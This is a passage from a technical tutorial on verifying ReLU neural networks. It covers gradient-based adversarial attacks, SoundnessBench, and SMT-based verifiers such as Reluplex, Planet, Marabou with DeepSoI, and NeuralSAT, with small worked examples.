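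If the attack starts at (0, 0) instead, only x3 is active, x5 is −2 and the gradient is (0.5, −0.5), so the attack raises x1 and lowers x2. It moves to (0.5, −0.5) and then to (1, −1), which raises x5 to −1.5 and then to −1. At (1, −1) neither neuron is active and the gradient is zero, so the attack stays there for its remaining steps, with a margin of −0.25.

These two runs are typical of the whole box. Neuron x4 is active where x1 + x2 > 1, which is 25% of the box, and every start there leads to (1, 2) because both inputs only ever increase. In another 68.75% of the box, only x3 is active. A step there raises x1 and lowers x2 by the same amount, so x1 + x2 doesn't change until one of them reaches the edge of the box, and even then it can't exceed 1. The attack therefore never reaches the region where x4 is active, whatever the step size. The last 6.25% is the flat piece, where x5 is −1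 and the attack can't move from its starting point.

So a random start fails with probability 0.75, and k independent starts all fail with probability 0.75ᵏ. That is 5.6% for 10 starts and just under 1% for 17.

With so few inputs, the attack is no better than sampling. If each start takes 20 steps, ten starts take 200 gradient computations, which is about as much work as 600 ordinary runs of the network. Using those 600 runs to test uniform samples would hit the triangle 96% of the time, against 94% for the attack. The gradient is more useful than sampling when there are many inputs, as on the driving networks that Shriver and colleagues tested.

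### Loss, step size, steps and restarts

The margin is the obvious quantity to increase, but many attacks on classifiers increase the cross-entropy loss instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This can fail when the network is very confident. In a two-class network, once the correct label's score leads by more than about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower that score becomes 0. The margin avoids this because it is a plain difference of scores.

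When there are several wrong labels, the margin's gradient reflects only the one closest to overtaking the correct label at the current point, even if another would be easier to reach in the end. An attack can instead run once for each wrong label, which takes nine times as much computation on a ten-class problem.

The step size matters most when the counterexamples lie away from the edges of the region. For example, a network with two ReLU neurons can compute the margin 0.01 − |x − 0.5| for one input x in [0, 1]. The counterexamples lie between 0.49 and 0.51. With a fixed step of 0.1, an attack that starts at 0.43 alternates between 0.43 and 0.53 forever. If the attack instead returns to its best point so far and halves the step whenever a step lowers the margin, it gets from 0.53 to 0.48 and then to 0.505, which is a counterexample. A tiny fixed step would also work, but it would take many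 more steps to cross the region.

Extra steps only help a run that is still making progress. On specification B, a run that has reached the flat piece won't move however many more steps it takes, so only a restart helps. Restarts also make better use of the hardware, because a graphics processor can run many of them in parallel, while the steps of a single run must happen in sequence.

PGD settings vary a lot. Kaulen and colleagues report that the proposers of one image-recognition benchmark in the 2025 competition ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, or up to 100,000 gradient computations per instance, and removed the instances on which it found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or 5 million gradient computations.

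### Attack suites

Since no single setting suits every network, people now tend to run several attacks together. Zhou and colleagues added AutoAttack, a widely used suite by Croce and Hein from 2020. It contains two versions of PGD, each with a different loss, that reduce their step size when progress stalls. It also contains an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and a random search that works even where the gradient is zero because it doesn't use gradients.

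Recent verifiers mix methods in a similar way. ACT, a framework from the University of New South Wales that entered the 2026 competition, combines stochastic optimisation with fuzzing, which mutates many inputs in parallel and checks each result. Ladner and colleagues describe how ACT also uses these runs to test its verifier, by comparing the sampled values with the bounds the verifier has computed. A value outside its bounds proves that the verifier has a bug, even if the search finds no counterexample.

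SobolBox, another competition entrant, takes its starting points from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random draws do, and then refines the best candidates with a local optimiser. The first 16 points of a two-dimensional Sobol sequence put one point in each cell of a 4-by-4 grid. For specification B, x4 is active throughout the top-right cell, so PGD from those 16 points is certain to succeed, while 16 random starts fail about 1% of the time. The guarantee doesn't carry over to networks with many inputs, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

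### Why attacks fail

Specification B combines two common causes of failure. The first is flat regions, where the neurons that connect the input to the output are all inactive. The gradient of a ReLU network is zero there, so a sign step leaves the input unchanged. The second is that the margin can have several local maxima. The gradient describes only the linear piece that contains the current point, and over most of the box, following it leads away from the counterexamples. An attack that only increases the margin can't cross the region of lower margin in between.

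Small violation regions are harder to find, but the difficulty depends on the share of starting points from which the uphill path ends at a counterexample. The triangle covers only 1/192 of the box, but a quarter of all starting points lead to it, 48 times as many as fall inside it. A small region at the top of a long slope is easy to find, while one of the same size on a narrow spike surrounded by flat ground is about as hard for PGD as for random sampling.

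Some operations also lack a useful gradient. Rounding and the sign function are the clearest examples because their output is constant except where it jumps, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere. One traffic-sign benchmark in the 2025 competition used networks with sign functions. An attacker can substitute the derivative of a similar smooth function, but the resulting direction is computed for a slightly different network and may be wrong for the real one. Sigmoid functions cause a milder form of this problem because they flatten out for large positive or negative inputs.

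### The first step of a verifier

A successful attack makes the rest of the verifier's work unnecessary, and a failed one usually costs seconds. So many verifiers attack first. *PEREGRiNN* (2020) describes a verifier of that name that begins by running the network on uniform samples. The NNV tool tries a fixed number of simulations before it computes any bounds. NeuralSAT first runs a randomised search adapted from the FFN paper, then PGD if that fails. Only if neither finds a valid counterexample, or a preset time runs out, does it start its exhaustive search, Duong and colleagues explain. (Their introduction calls the prototype free of such fast paths, but the later and more detailed account describes this one.)

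Attacks can also speed up a verifier without determining whether a specification holds. *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness* (2024) reports that its tool, VHAGaR, became 78.6 times faster by using adversarial attacks and dependencies between neurons. Because that figure combines both techniques, the speedup from attacks alone could be much smaller.

How long should the attack run before the exhaustive search takes over? Suppose that the specification has a 50% chance of being violated, that a restart finds an existing violation 25% of the time, and that a restart takes 0.1 seconds and the exhaustive search 100 seconds. Another restart is then worth trying as long as

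P(violated, given the failures so far) × 0.25 × 100 s > 0.1 s.

The left side falls with every failure, and the attack should stop after 20 restarts, or two seconds. In practice the 25% has to be guessed, and a run of failures is a reason to lower the guess and stop sooner. Spending a few percent of the total time on the attack seems a reasonable default when the search has a good chance of finishing. The competitions of 2025 and 2026 gave no bonus for speed, so a longer attack there does no harm unless it leaves the search too little time.

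When a network is so large that an exhaustive search has almost no chance of finishing, the attack should get nearly all of the available time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that a large gap remains between the networks that tools can fully verify and those in use.

### What a failed attack is worth

A long run of failures nearly proves that the specification holds only if any violation would be about as easy to find as the one in specification B. Suppose instead that the specification has a 50% chance of holding, a 25% chance of having an easy violation, which each restart finds a quarter of the time, and a 25% chance of having a hidden violation, which restarts practically never find. Ten failures nearly rule out the easy violation, but they raise the probability that the specification holds only from 50% to 65%. More restarts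 cannot raise it above 67%, because they fail whether the specification holds or has a hidden violation.

SobolBox nevertheless reports unsat when its search fails to find a counterexample. Its own description in the 2025 competition report calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. With 10 points for a right answer and −150 for a wrong one, such a guess gains points on average if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. In practice the threshold is lower, because a wrong unsat is detected only when another tool produces a valid counterexample.

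### Measuring what attacks miss

Measuring how many violations an attack misses requires a complete verifier that finishes. For a classifier, PGD accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still labels correctly under attack, and verifiable accuracy is the share for which the verifier proves that no perturbation of the given size changes the correct label. If the verifier settles every case, PGD accuracy minus verifiable accuracy is exactly the share of inputs with a counterexample that PGD missed.

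*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) compared PGD accuracy with verifiable accuracy for networks whose weights and activations take only two values. At the smallest perturbation size, training against stronger perturbations raised the verifiable accuracy but lowered the PGD accuracy. Choosing a network by PGD accuracy alone would therefore have favored the less robust one, on which PGD missed more violations. PGD may well work better on ordinary ReLU networks, because binarized networks are close to a worst case for gradients.

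SoundnessBench instead plants the violations. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks, each with ten inputs that had a counterexample planted nearby and ten that did not. One part of the training loss made the network misclassify each planted counterexample, but it had no further effect once the wrong label led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the counterexample easier to find. The other part trained the network to withstand PGD, using the perturbations from the latest 300 rounds of training.

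The next attack used 5 million gradient computations, and AutoAttack followed. Of the 260 instances with a planted counterexample, the attacks falsified 54 and missed 206. They found no counterexamples in the 260 regular instances, so attack results alone do not distinguish the 206 missed instances from the regular ones.

The planted counterexamples lie near the corners of their boxes, where sign steps tend to end up. This should have helped PGD, but a box with 25 inputs has about 34 million corners, and the violations are shallow. On one network, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly labelled point was 0.00026, in a box of width 1. Crossing the box in steps of that size would take about 3,800 steps. Zhou and colleagues measured this distance with PGD, which may have missed closer points.

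Complete verifiers found a few of the hidden counterexamples within a limit of 100 seconds. Based on the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier, found 10 of the 206 when splitting on neurons and 7 when splitting on inputs. NeuralSAT found 6 and 10 respectively, and PyRAT, another verifier, found none. The highest percentage in the results, 65% for α,β-CROWN on sigmoid networks, represents only 4 of 11 counterexamples, because it averages the rates for two networks, one of which has a single hidden counterexample.

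These results don't show how often attacks miss violations in ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues built these networks to defeat attacks and kept only the instances where the attacks failed. Competition benchmarks don't show this either, because some of their designers removed instances that PGD could falsify or adjusted the perturbation size until a simple PGD attack failed. When Duong and colleagues compared six tools on 136 known violations, the other tools didn't report whether an attack or the main search had found each one.

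There is some evidence that hidden violations are uncommon in practice. For the same comparison, Duong and colleagues generated a set of robustness problems and discarded those that α,β-CROWN and another verifier could solve within 20 seconds. All 60 remaining problems were unsat, so the tools had apparently found any violations in the original set quickly. However, this evidence comes from one small family of image networks.

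An attack on a robustness specification is more informative when run at several perturbation sizes. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues study the critical ε of an input, the largest perturbation size at which the label provably cannot change. Katz and colleagues had placed this value between 0.025 and 0.05 at one point of an ACAS Xu network. An attack at 0.03 would have narrowed that range only if it succeeded. For some of the larger image networks, Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification took too much computation to locate the critical ε precisely, which leaves a range of sizes where the attack has failed and no proof exists.

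## Encoding the search for a violation as an SMT problem

A failed attack doesn't establish whether a violation exists. To find out, a verifier can write the question as a logical formula and give it to a solver that either finds a solution or proves that there is none. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the task of deciding whether such a formula has a solution when its basic statements belong to a particular theory, here linear arithmetic over the real numbers. ReLU networks can be expressed exactly in this theory.

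### The formula

For specification B on the small network, with z3 and z4 for the pre-activations, a counterexample has to satisfy all of these at once:

- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 2
- z3 = −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1
- z4 = x1 + x2 − 1
- (z3 > 0 and x3 = z3) or (z3 ≤ 0 and x3 = 0)
- (z4 > 0 and x4 = z4) or (z4 ≤ 0 and x4 = 0)
- x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1
- x5 > −0.75

The last line is the negated specification. If the solver returns sat, it also returns a value for every variable, and the values of x1 and x2 are the counterexample.

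Each ReLU contributes one either/or constraint, and the other constraints are linear equations or inequalities. In SMT-LIB, the either/or constraint is written as an if-then-else expression: x3 equals z3 if z3 ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

### Why general-purpose solvers struggle

Most SMT solvers use DPLL(T), in which a Boolean solver picks one side of each "or" and a theory solver checks whether the linear constraints picked so far are consistent. If they are not, the Boolean solver must change one of its choices.

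This works well when a few choices are enough to produce a contradiction, but they rarely are in the plain encoding of a network. For example, specification A is true, so the solver has to refute x5 > 0. If it first assumes that x4 is inactive, then x5 = −x3 − 1, which can't be positive in the real network because x3 is never negative. But the solver has not yet decided whether x3 is active, so no linear constraint applies to x3, and x3 = −2 gives x5 = 1. The theory solver detects the contradiction only after the Boolean solver has decided x3 too. With 300 neurons, the solver may have to make a great many choices before it reaches each contradiction.

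SMT solvers also normally compute with exact fractions, which Katz and colleagues put at ten or more times slower than floating point. A large network can require millions of steps, and the numerators and denominators may grow along the way.

Katz and colleagues tried four SMT solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks. Each query tested whether some output can reach a given constant, and all eight were satisfiable. With four hours per query, Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five, apparently whenever it had to split cases.

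The encoding may partly explain Gurobi's result. Katz and colleagues used an on/off variable for each neuron and a very large constant M that cancels the constraints of whichever case doesn't apply. Optimisers like Gurobi let the on/off variable take fractional values when computing bounds, and a huge M then leaves the neuron's output almost unconstrained. Gurobi did much better in a later comparison that added the triangle relaxation, described below.

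### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, solved all eight queries in 2 to 93 seconds each. The name stands for "ReLU with simplex". Reluplex treats each ReLU as a basic constraint of the theory, so the Boolean solver doesn't have to decide at the start whether each ReLU is active or inactive.

The simplex method keeps a current value for every variable. The equations always hold, but some variables may lie outside their bounds. The method repeatedly picks one of these, moves it back to its bound, and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true. Reluplex also temporarily allows a neuron's output to differ from the ReLU of its pre-activation. Once all variables are within bounds, it picks a neuron where the two differ and changes either the output or the pre-activation to make them match. If this pushes another variable out of bounds, the solver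 fixes that next.

The table shows one possible run on specification B. It uses the constraint x5 ≥ −0.7 to avoid the strict inequality, and this constraint is slightly stronger than a violation requires.

| Step | x1, x2 | z3, x3 | z4, x4 | x5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1 |
| 1. Raise x5 to its bound by raising x4 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 2. Set x3 to z3; x4 rises to keep x5 fixed | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 1.3 | −0.7 |
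| 3. Raise z4 to x4 by moving the inputs | 0.3, 2 | 1.85, 1 | 1.3, 1.3 | −0.7 |
| 4. Set x3 to z3; x4 rises again | 0.3, 2 | 1.85, 1.85 | 1.3, 2.15 | −0.7 |
| 5. Raise z4 as far as the box allows | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.85 | 2, 2.15 | −0.7 |
| 6. Set x3 to z3; x4 falls | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 1.8 | −0.7 |
| 7. Set x4 to z4; x5 rises | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 | −0.5 |

Every constraint now holds, so (1, 2) is a counterexample. The solver found it without assuming that either neuron is active or inactive.

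In step 7, the solver could instead have lowered z4 to 1.8. That would have moved x1 to 0.8 and z3 to 1.6, so x3 would no longer have matched z3. Repairs of this kind can keep approaching a solution without reaching it. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each neuron, including the simplex pivots (exchanges of variables) they require, and splits the neuron when the count reaches five. Katz and colleagues chose five by experiment, but any fixed limit guarantees that the search ends.

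Many neurons never need a split. The solver derives tighter bounds on the variables as it works, and if these show that a neuron's pre-activation is always positive, the solver fixes that neuron as active. On ACAS Xu, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to fix all the others.

Reluplex can also treat a neuron as active if its pre-activation falls only slightly below zero. Any solution it then finds also solves the original problem, but if it finds none, the original problem may still have one.

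### What Reluplex achieved on ACAS Xu

Reluplex was the first tool to settle questions about networks of this size, about ten times larger than those earlier methods could handle. It proved property 1 on 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took a total of 110 hours and 1.5 million splits. The deepest search, on property 8, nested splits 69 deep, far short of 300.

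Reluplex was slow at finding counterexamples compared with tools from a few years later. The 35 violations of property 2 took 39 minutes each on average, and the violation of property 8 took 11 hours. FFN, the sampling tool described earlier, found most of these violations in seconds, though on a different computer. It also falsified property 7, on which Reluplex timed out. Unlike a sampling tool, however, Reluplex could also report that no violation exists (unsat).

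Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots, and rebuilt its equations when the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say these measures increase confidence but don't guarantee soundness. Later work still builds on the algorithm, for example *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which deals with convolutional networks.

### Planet: a relaxation with a SAT solver

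Planet, which Ehlers presented in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, instead uses a modified version of the SAT solver MiniSat to decide which neurons are active and which are inactive. Before each new decision, Planet solves a linear program to check whether a violation is still possible, using exact lines for the decided neurons and triangles for the rest.

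The triangles remove the difficulty with specification A described above. They include x3 ≥ 0, so once x4 is inactive, the linear program limits x5 to at most −1 and rules out the whole case without a decision about x3.

Planet also tightens the triangles before the search begins, by adding the negated specification to the linear program and computing new bounds for every neuron. This helps more than one might expect. In the small network, a violation with x5 ≥ −0.7 requires x4 to be at least 0.3. The first triangle for x4 assumes that z4 can be as low as −4. With the extra constraint, the lowest possible value of z4 is −3.04, which gives a narrower triangle, which in turn gives a higher minimum. Within seven rounds the minimum is above zero, so x4 must be active in any violation. It follows that x3 must be active too, and a single exact linear program then finds a counterexample. (Planet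 stops tightening when a round changes the bounds by less than 1 in total, so it might leave some of this to the search.)

During the search, Planet fixes more neurons by passing bounds through the network, which takes much less time than solving a linear program. It also uses each linear program to minimize the outputs of the undecided neurons. This pushes them towards the bottom edges of their triangles, where the relaxation matches the real ReLU. In the small network, the smallest possible value of x3 + x4 is 0.3. Since this is above zero, at least one of the two neurons must be active, and Planet adds this as a constraint for the SAT solver.

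Ehlers tested Planet on 500 problems from a small network that predicts vehicle collisions. Yices and Gurobi took too long to be practical on the plain encoding. Adding the linear constraints from Planet's relaxation helped both, and Gurobi was then slightly faster than Planet on most problems. So the relaxation, more than Planet's specialised search, seems to account for the improvement, at least on this network.

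His second test used a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes. Planet searched for an image whose score for "2" led every other score by a given amount. It found one with a lead of 20 in four and a half minutes and one with a lead of 30 in 33 minutes. It proved in less than five minutes that no image reaches a lead of 50, but it ran out of time after four hours on a lead of 35. The hard cases lie near the boundary between sat and unsat, where counterexamples are rare but the relaxation is too loose to exclude them.

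Planet reports sat only once it has fixed every neuron. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) criticises Planet for being unable to stop early at a promising point and for having no heuristic for choosing which neuron to split. The second criticism is not quite right, since Planet uses MiniSat's selection rule, but that rule ignores the network's structure.

### Minimising the total violation

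Planet's objective only approximates the disagreement between the relaxation and the network. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, measure it exactly. For a neuron with pre-activation z and output x, they define the error as

E = min(x − z, x).

The first term is the distance from the active case, where x = z, and the second is the distance from the inactive case, where x = 0. Inside the triangle neither term is negative, so E is 0 exactly when the neuron behaves like a real ReLU. The sum of infeasibilities is the total over all neurons:

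f = Σ min(xᵢ − zᵢ, xᵢ).

Any point of the relaxation where f = 0 is a genuine counterexample. If the minimum of f is above zero, no counterexample exists.

A linear program can't minimise f directly because of the minimum inside the sum. But once someone chooses one of the two terms for each neuron, the sum becomes linear. The procedure, named DeepSoI, searches over these choices:

1. Find any point of the relaxation and choose each neuron's term according to the sign of its pre-activation there.
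2. Minimise the resulting sum with a linear program. If the minimum is 0, return the counterexample.
3. Switch the term of one random neuron and minimise again.
4. Keep the switch if the minimum falls. If it rises by d, keep the switch with probability e^(−10d), and otherwise undo it.
5. Return to step 3, unless the number of undone switches has reached a limit, normally two. In that case, split a neuron and start again in each part.

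The search can leave a local minimum because it occasionally keeps a worse choice. It keeps a rise of 0.1 in 37% of cases and a rise of 0.5 in less than 1%.

On specification B, the relaxation's first solution is the input (1, −1) with x4 = 1. Since z4 is −1 there, DeepSoI picks the inactive term for x4 and minimises (x3 − z3) + x4. The minimum is 0.3, because any violation with x5 ≥ −0.7 requires x4 ≥ 0.3. Switching x4 to its active term changes the objective to (x3 − z3) + (x4 − z4), which can reach 0, for instance at (1, 2), so one switch is enough.

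PGD failed from three quarters of its starting points on the same problem because it couldn't cross the region of lower margin. DeepSoI requires a violation from the start and lets neurons temporarily break their activation functions, so that region doesn't block it. Reluplex also allows such errors, but its repairs can leave the relaxation and repeat in a cycle until a split ends it. Wu and colleagues prove that DeepSoI's search would find a solution, if one exists, if it ran long enough, though they can't say how long.

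### The effect on satisfiable instances

Wu and colleagues ran 990 problems on 11 image networks, with a one-hour limit for each problem. A search that only solved the relaxation at each step finished 463. A search that used DeepSoI instead, with the same rule for choosing splits, finished 711. Splitting the neuron with the largest estimated effect on f raised the total to 730.

These totals combine satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems. A comparison with ERAN, another complete verifier, shows the effect on satisfiable problems more clearly. With two processor threads each, the DeepSoI version finished 742 problems and ERAN finished 673. The two did about equally well on unsatisfiable problems, so most of the difference came from satisfiable ones. ERAN finished more problems when the time limit was under 30 seconds, perhaps because DeepSoI spends longer on each step.

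A smaller experiment on 360 problems varied the limit on undone switches, with a higher limit allowing more local search. When the limit rose from one to six, the number of counterexamples found rose from 192 to 207, while the number of proofs fell from 91 to 89. More local search could still shorten proofs. On the unsatisfiable problems that every setting solved, the average number of subproblems fell from 12,948 with a limit of one to 5,586 with a limit of four. The average time was 98 seconds with a limit of one, 84 with three and 188 with six. Wu and colleagues believe the savings come from reusing bounds that the solver derives during the local search.

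The most interesting result is that DeepSoI often found smaller perturbations than AutoAttack had. Wu and colleagues took 40 images of digits for each of three networks, 120 cases in all. They used AutoAttack to find the smallest perturbation it could, then used DeepSoI to search for a smaller one, reducing the size by 2% at a time. DeepSoI succeeded in 53% of the cases, with an average reduction of 26% and a maximum of 58%. These were ordinary networks with no planted counterexamples, so a strong attack suite can miss violations well below the size at which it first succeeds. However, DeepSoI had up to half an hour to find them, far longer than most people run an attack.

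### Marabou

Wu and colleagues built DeepSoI into Marabou, an open-source solver that began in 2019 as a new implementation of Reluplex. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) report in *Marabou 2.0* that DeepSoI has since replaced the Reluplex procedure as the default because it was consistently faster in their tests.

Marabou now computes bounds through the whole network each time it reaches a new subproblem, and passes them to the search. If the relaxation still allows a violation, DeepSoI looks for one, and Marabou splits a neuron if that fails. Early versions added new equations to the simplex system for each split, which meant recomputing the whole system. Version 2.0 introduces an extra variable for each case in advance, so a split only changes a bound. This change alone more than halved the running time of the simplex part.

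Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 problems from earlier applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. Marabou can also run several copies of the search with different random seeds, which suits DeepSoI because one copy may find a counterexample early. For networks with at most ten inputs, it can instead divide the input region among processors.

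To check whether a robot's navigation network could send it round in a loop forever, researchers encoded k copies of the network, one for each time step, and required the last state to equal the first. The solver Marabou found such loops in cases where gradient-based searches found none, and the researchers later saw some of them on a real robot.

### Restricting the problem to finite choices

Two early lines of work avoided reasoning about real-valued ReLUs by making the set of possibilities finite. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) starts with an image and a set of small changes, called manipulations, that should not affect the image's label. Its tool, DLV, exhaustively searches combinations of these changes and uses Z3 to carry the analysis from one layer to the next. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural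 Networks* (2018), the method worked on VGG16, an image network far larger than any Reluplex could handle.

A misclassified image that DLV finds is a real counterexample, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because Huang and colleagues claim completeness only if the manipulations are minimal, meaning that no smaller change could matter. This condition holds when the inputs are discrete. Katz and colleagues object that an unsat answer therefore depends on a finite set of points correctly representing an infinite region. Their objection is stronger for aircraft sensors than for digital images, whose pixels take a limited number of values.

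In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska and colleagues (2017) make the network discrete instead. Weights and activations in a binarised network take only two values, so a neuron's output depends only on whether the number of inputs that agree with its weights reaches a threshold. Boolean formulas can express this condition exactly, so a plain SAT solver can handle the query without real arithmetic or rounding. A sat or unsat result is conclusive for the binarised network, but it does not carry over to a full-precision network trained for the same task.

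### What postponing the splits gave up

In the paper that introduced NeuralSAT, Duong and colleagues argue that Planet and Reluplex, by moving the either/or constraints out of the Boolean solver and splitting only on demand, gave up three techniques that make modern SMT solvers fast: clause learning (recording why a combination of choices failed), theory propagation (using the theory solver to deduce further choices) and restarts.

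For Reluplex, Katz and colleagues describe a way to undo several splits at once when an earlier one caused the contradiction, but they don't describe learned clauses or restarts, and they list better conflict analysis as future work. Reluplex's bound tightening can also fix neurons as active or inactive without a split, which is effectively theory propagation. Marabou lacked clause learning for years. Its developers were still adding it in 2024, and *PICID* (2025) derives learned clauses from Marabou's proofs of unsatisfiability.

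Planet combined a relaxation with clause learning in 2017, although Duong and colleagues present the combination as something that earlier verifiers lacked. In Planet, MiniSat makes the decisions and learns clauses as usual. When the linear program finds a contradiction, Planet identifies a small set of neurons responsible and records a clause that survives restarts. It also deduces the state of further neurons after each decision. Planet uses a slower linear-programming library and looser bounds than NeuralSAT.

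## DPLL(T) search with learned clauses

Like Planet, NeuralSAT combines learned clauses with a relaxation. Its search follows DPLL(T), which extends an early-1960s algorithm by Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland for finding true/false values that satisfy a Boolean formula. The T stands for the theory, here linear arithmetic. Clause learning, or conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) in full, dates from the 1990s.

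### From neurons to Boolean variables

NeuralSAT creates one Boolean variable for each hidden neuron. The variable is true when the neuron is active. In the small network, v4 = true means x1 + x2 − 1 > 0, and v4 = false means x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 0. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins literals with "or", so at least one of them has to be true for the clause to hold.

At the start, the only clauses are "v3 or not v3" and "v4 or not v4", which are always true, so the Boolean solver has no information about the network. It gets all of that information during the search, when the theory solver fixes a neuron or rejects a combination of cases.

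### The search loop

In simplified form, the algorithm that Duong and colleagues give is:

```
clauses ← { "v or not v" for every neuron }
repeat                                  # one pass per restart
    assignment ← empty;  level ← 0
    repeat
        ok ← UnitPropagation(clauses, assignment)
        if ok:  ok ← TheoryCheck(assignment)     # may fix more neurons
        if ok:
            if every neuron has a value:  return sat
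            level ← level + 1
            choose a neuron without a value and assign it one
        else:
            if level = 0:  return unsat
            clause ← AnalyseConflict(assignment)
            level ← second-highest level in clause, or 0 if it has one literal
            erase every assignment made above level
            add clause to clauses
            if a restart is due:  leave the inner loop
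```

The decision level is the number of decisions currently in force. The solver records the level at which it made each assignment so that it can later undo a decision and everything that followed from it.

To choose a neuron, NeuralSAT quickly estimates the output bounds that would result from each candidate split and favours the neuron whose split does most to rule out a violation. It then assigns that neuron a random value. This rule is geared towards proofs because it favours splits that make the problem infeasible.

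The solver applies the clauses through unit propagation. If all literals of a clause but one are false, the last one must be true. For example, after the decision a = false, the clause "a or b" forces b to be true. That may leave another clause with only one unassigned literal and the rest false, so the solver repeats the step until nothing changes or two clauses require opposite values for the same variable.

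The theory check then tests whether the chosen cases are compatible with the network and with a violation:

1. Solve a linear program with exact lines for the decided neurons. The program leaves out the ReLU constraints of undecided neurons. If it has no solution, report a conflict.
2. If every neuron has a value and the program has a solution, that solution is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, use the program to narrow the range of each input.
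4. Compute bounds on all neurons and outputs with a relaxation. If the output bounds exclude a violation, report a conflict.
5. Fix every undecided neuron whose bounds lie on one side of zero.

The last step is theory propagation. SMT researchers consider it inefficient to test every open variable each time, but Duong and colleagues measured an average overhead of about 4%. This is plausible because a verifier has to bound the hidden neurons anyway before it can bound the outputs.

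### Learning a clause by resolution

When propagation ends in a contradiction, the solver works out which decisions caused it. It uses the resolution rule: from "P or b" and "Q or not b" it follows that "P or Q", because b is either true or false. Duong and colleagues illustrate this with four clauses:

- c1: not v1 or v2
- c2: not v1 or v3 or v5
- c3: not v2 or v4
- c4: not v3 or not v4

Suppose v5 became false at level 3 and the solver has just decided v1 = true at level 6. Then c1 forces v2 to be true, c3 forces v4 and c2 forces v3. Now both literals of c4 are false. The analysis starts from c4 and repeatedly removes the most recently assigned variable by resolving with the clause that forced it.

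| Variable removed | Resolved with | Resulting clause |
|---|---|---|
| – | – | not v3 or not v4 |
| v3 | c2 | not v1 or not v4 or v5 |
| v4 | c3 | not v1 or not v2 or v5 |
| v2 | c1 | not v1 or v5 |

It stops when only one literal comes from the current level. Here that literal is "not v1", and the learned clause is "not v1 or v5". (The paper once misprints it as "v1 or v5".) The other literal, v5, comes from level 3, so the solver returns to level 3 and erases everything later. v5 is still false there, so the new clause immediately forces v1 to be false.

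Ordinary backtracking would have gone back only to level 5. The decisions at levels 4 and 5 did not contribute to the contradiction, so keeping them would have led to useless search. Skipping irrelevant levels is called backjumping.

### Specification A: four iterations to unsat

Specification A requires x5 ≤ 0, so the solver looks for an input with x5 > 0. Duong and colleagues trace the run as follows.

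| Iteration | Neurons with a value | Theory check | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x5 ≤ 1, so a violation is possible | Decide x4 inactive, level 1 |
| 2 | x4 inactive | x5 ≤ −1, conflict | Learn "x4 active", return to level 0 |
| 3 | x4 active | x3 ≥ 0.5 and x5 ≤ 0.5, so a violation is possible | Fix x3 as active |
| 4 | x4 and x3 active | No solution, conflict | No decision left to undo: unsat |

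In iteration 2, x4 is 0 and x5 = −x3 − 1, which cannot exceed −1. Only one decision is in force, so the learned clause has a single literal, and unit propagation applies it at the start of iteration 3. The theory check then finds that x3 must be active too, because its lower bound is above zero. With both neurons active, x5 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5 in the box. This conflict occurs at level 0, where no assignment depends on a decision, so the box contains no violation.

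The trace uses loose bounds to keep the arithmetic simple. The triangle relaxation proves specification A without any search, as shown earlier.

### Specification B: the same path to a counterexample

For specification B, the solver looks for x5 > −0.75. The first three iterations have the same bounds and steps as before. The initial upper bound of 1 on x5 allows a violation. Assuming x4 is inactive gives x5 ≤ −1, which rules out a violation, so the solver learns the clause "x4 active". The theory check then fixes x3 as active, and the resulting upper bound of 0.5 still allows a violation.

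This time the linear program in iteration 4 has solutions. If it maximises x5, it returns (1, 2) with x5 = −0.5. Every neuron has a value, so the program describes the network exactly and the answer is sat.

The learned clause had little effect in this example. If the random choice in iteration 1 had been "x4 active", the solver would have reached (1, 2) one iteration sooner without learning a clause. In practice, NeuralSAT would probably not have started the search, because it runs its attacks first.

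The search, like Planet, returns sat only once every neuron has a value. A verifier could instead run the network on the linear program's solution after each step and stop at the first real violation, but the published algorithm doesn't include this test. On a large network, the time to reach a sat result depends mostly on how many neurons the theory check fixes without a decision.

### What a learned clause is worth

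Duong and colleagues measure a clause by how many assignments it excludes. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ assignments, and a clause of c literals excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ of them. In the largest network they tested, n was 62,464 and the average clause had 16 literals, so a clause of that length excludes 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ assignments. They conclude that the reduction grows combinatorially as problems get larger.

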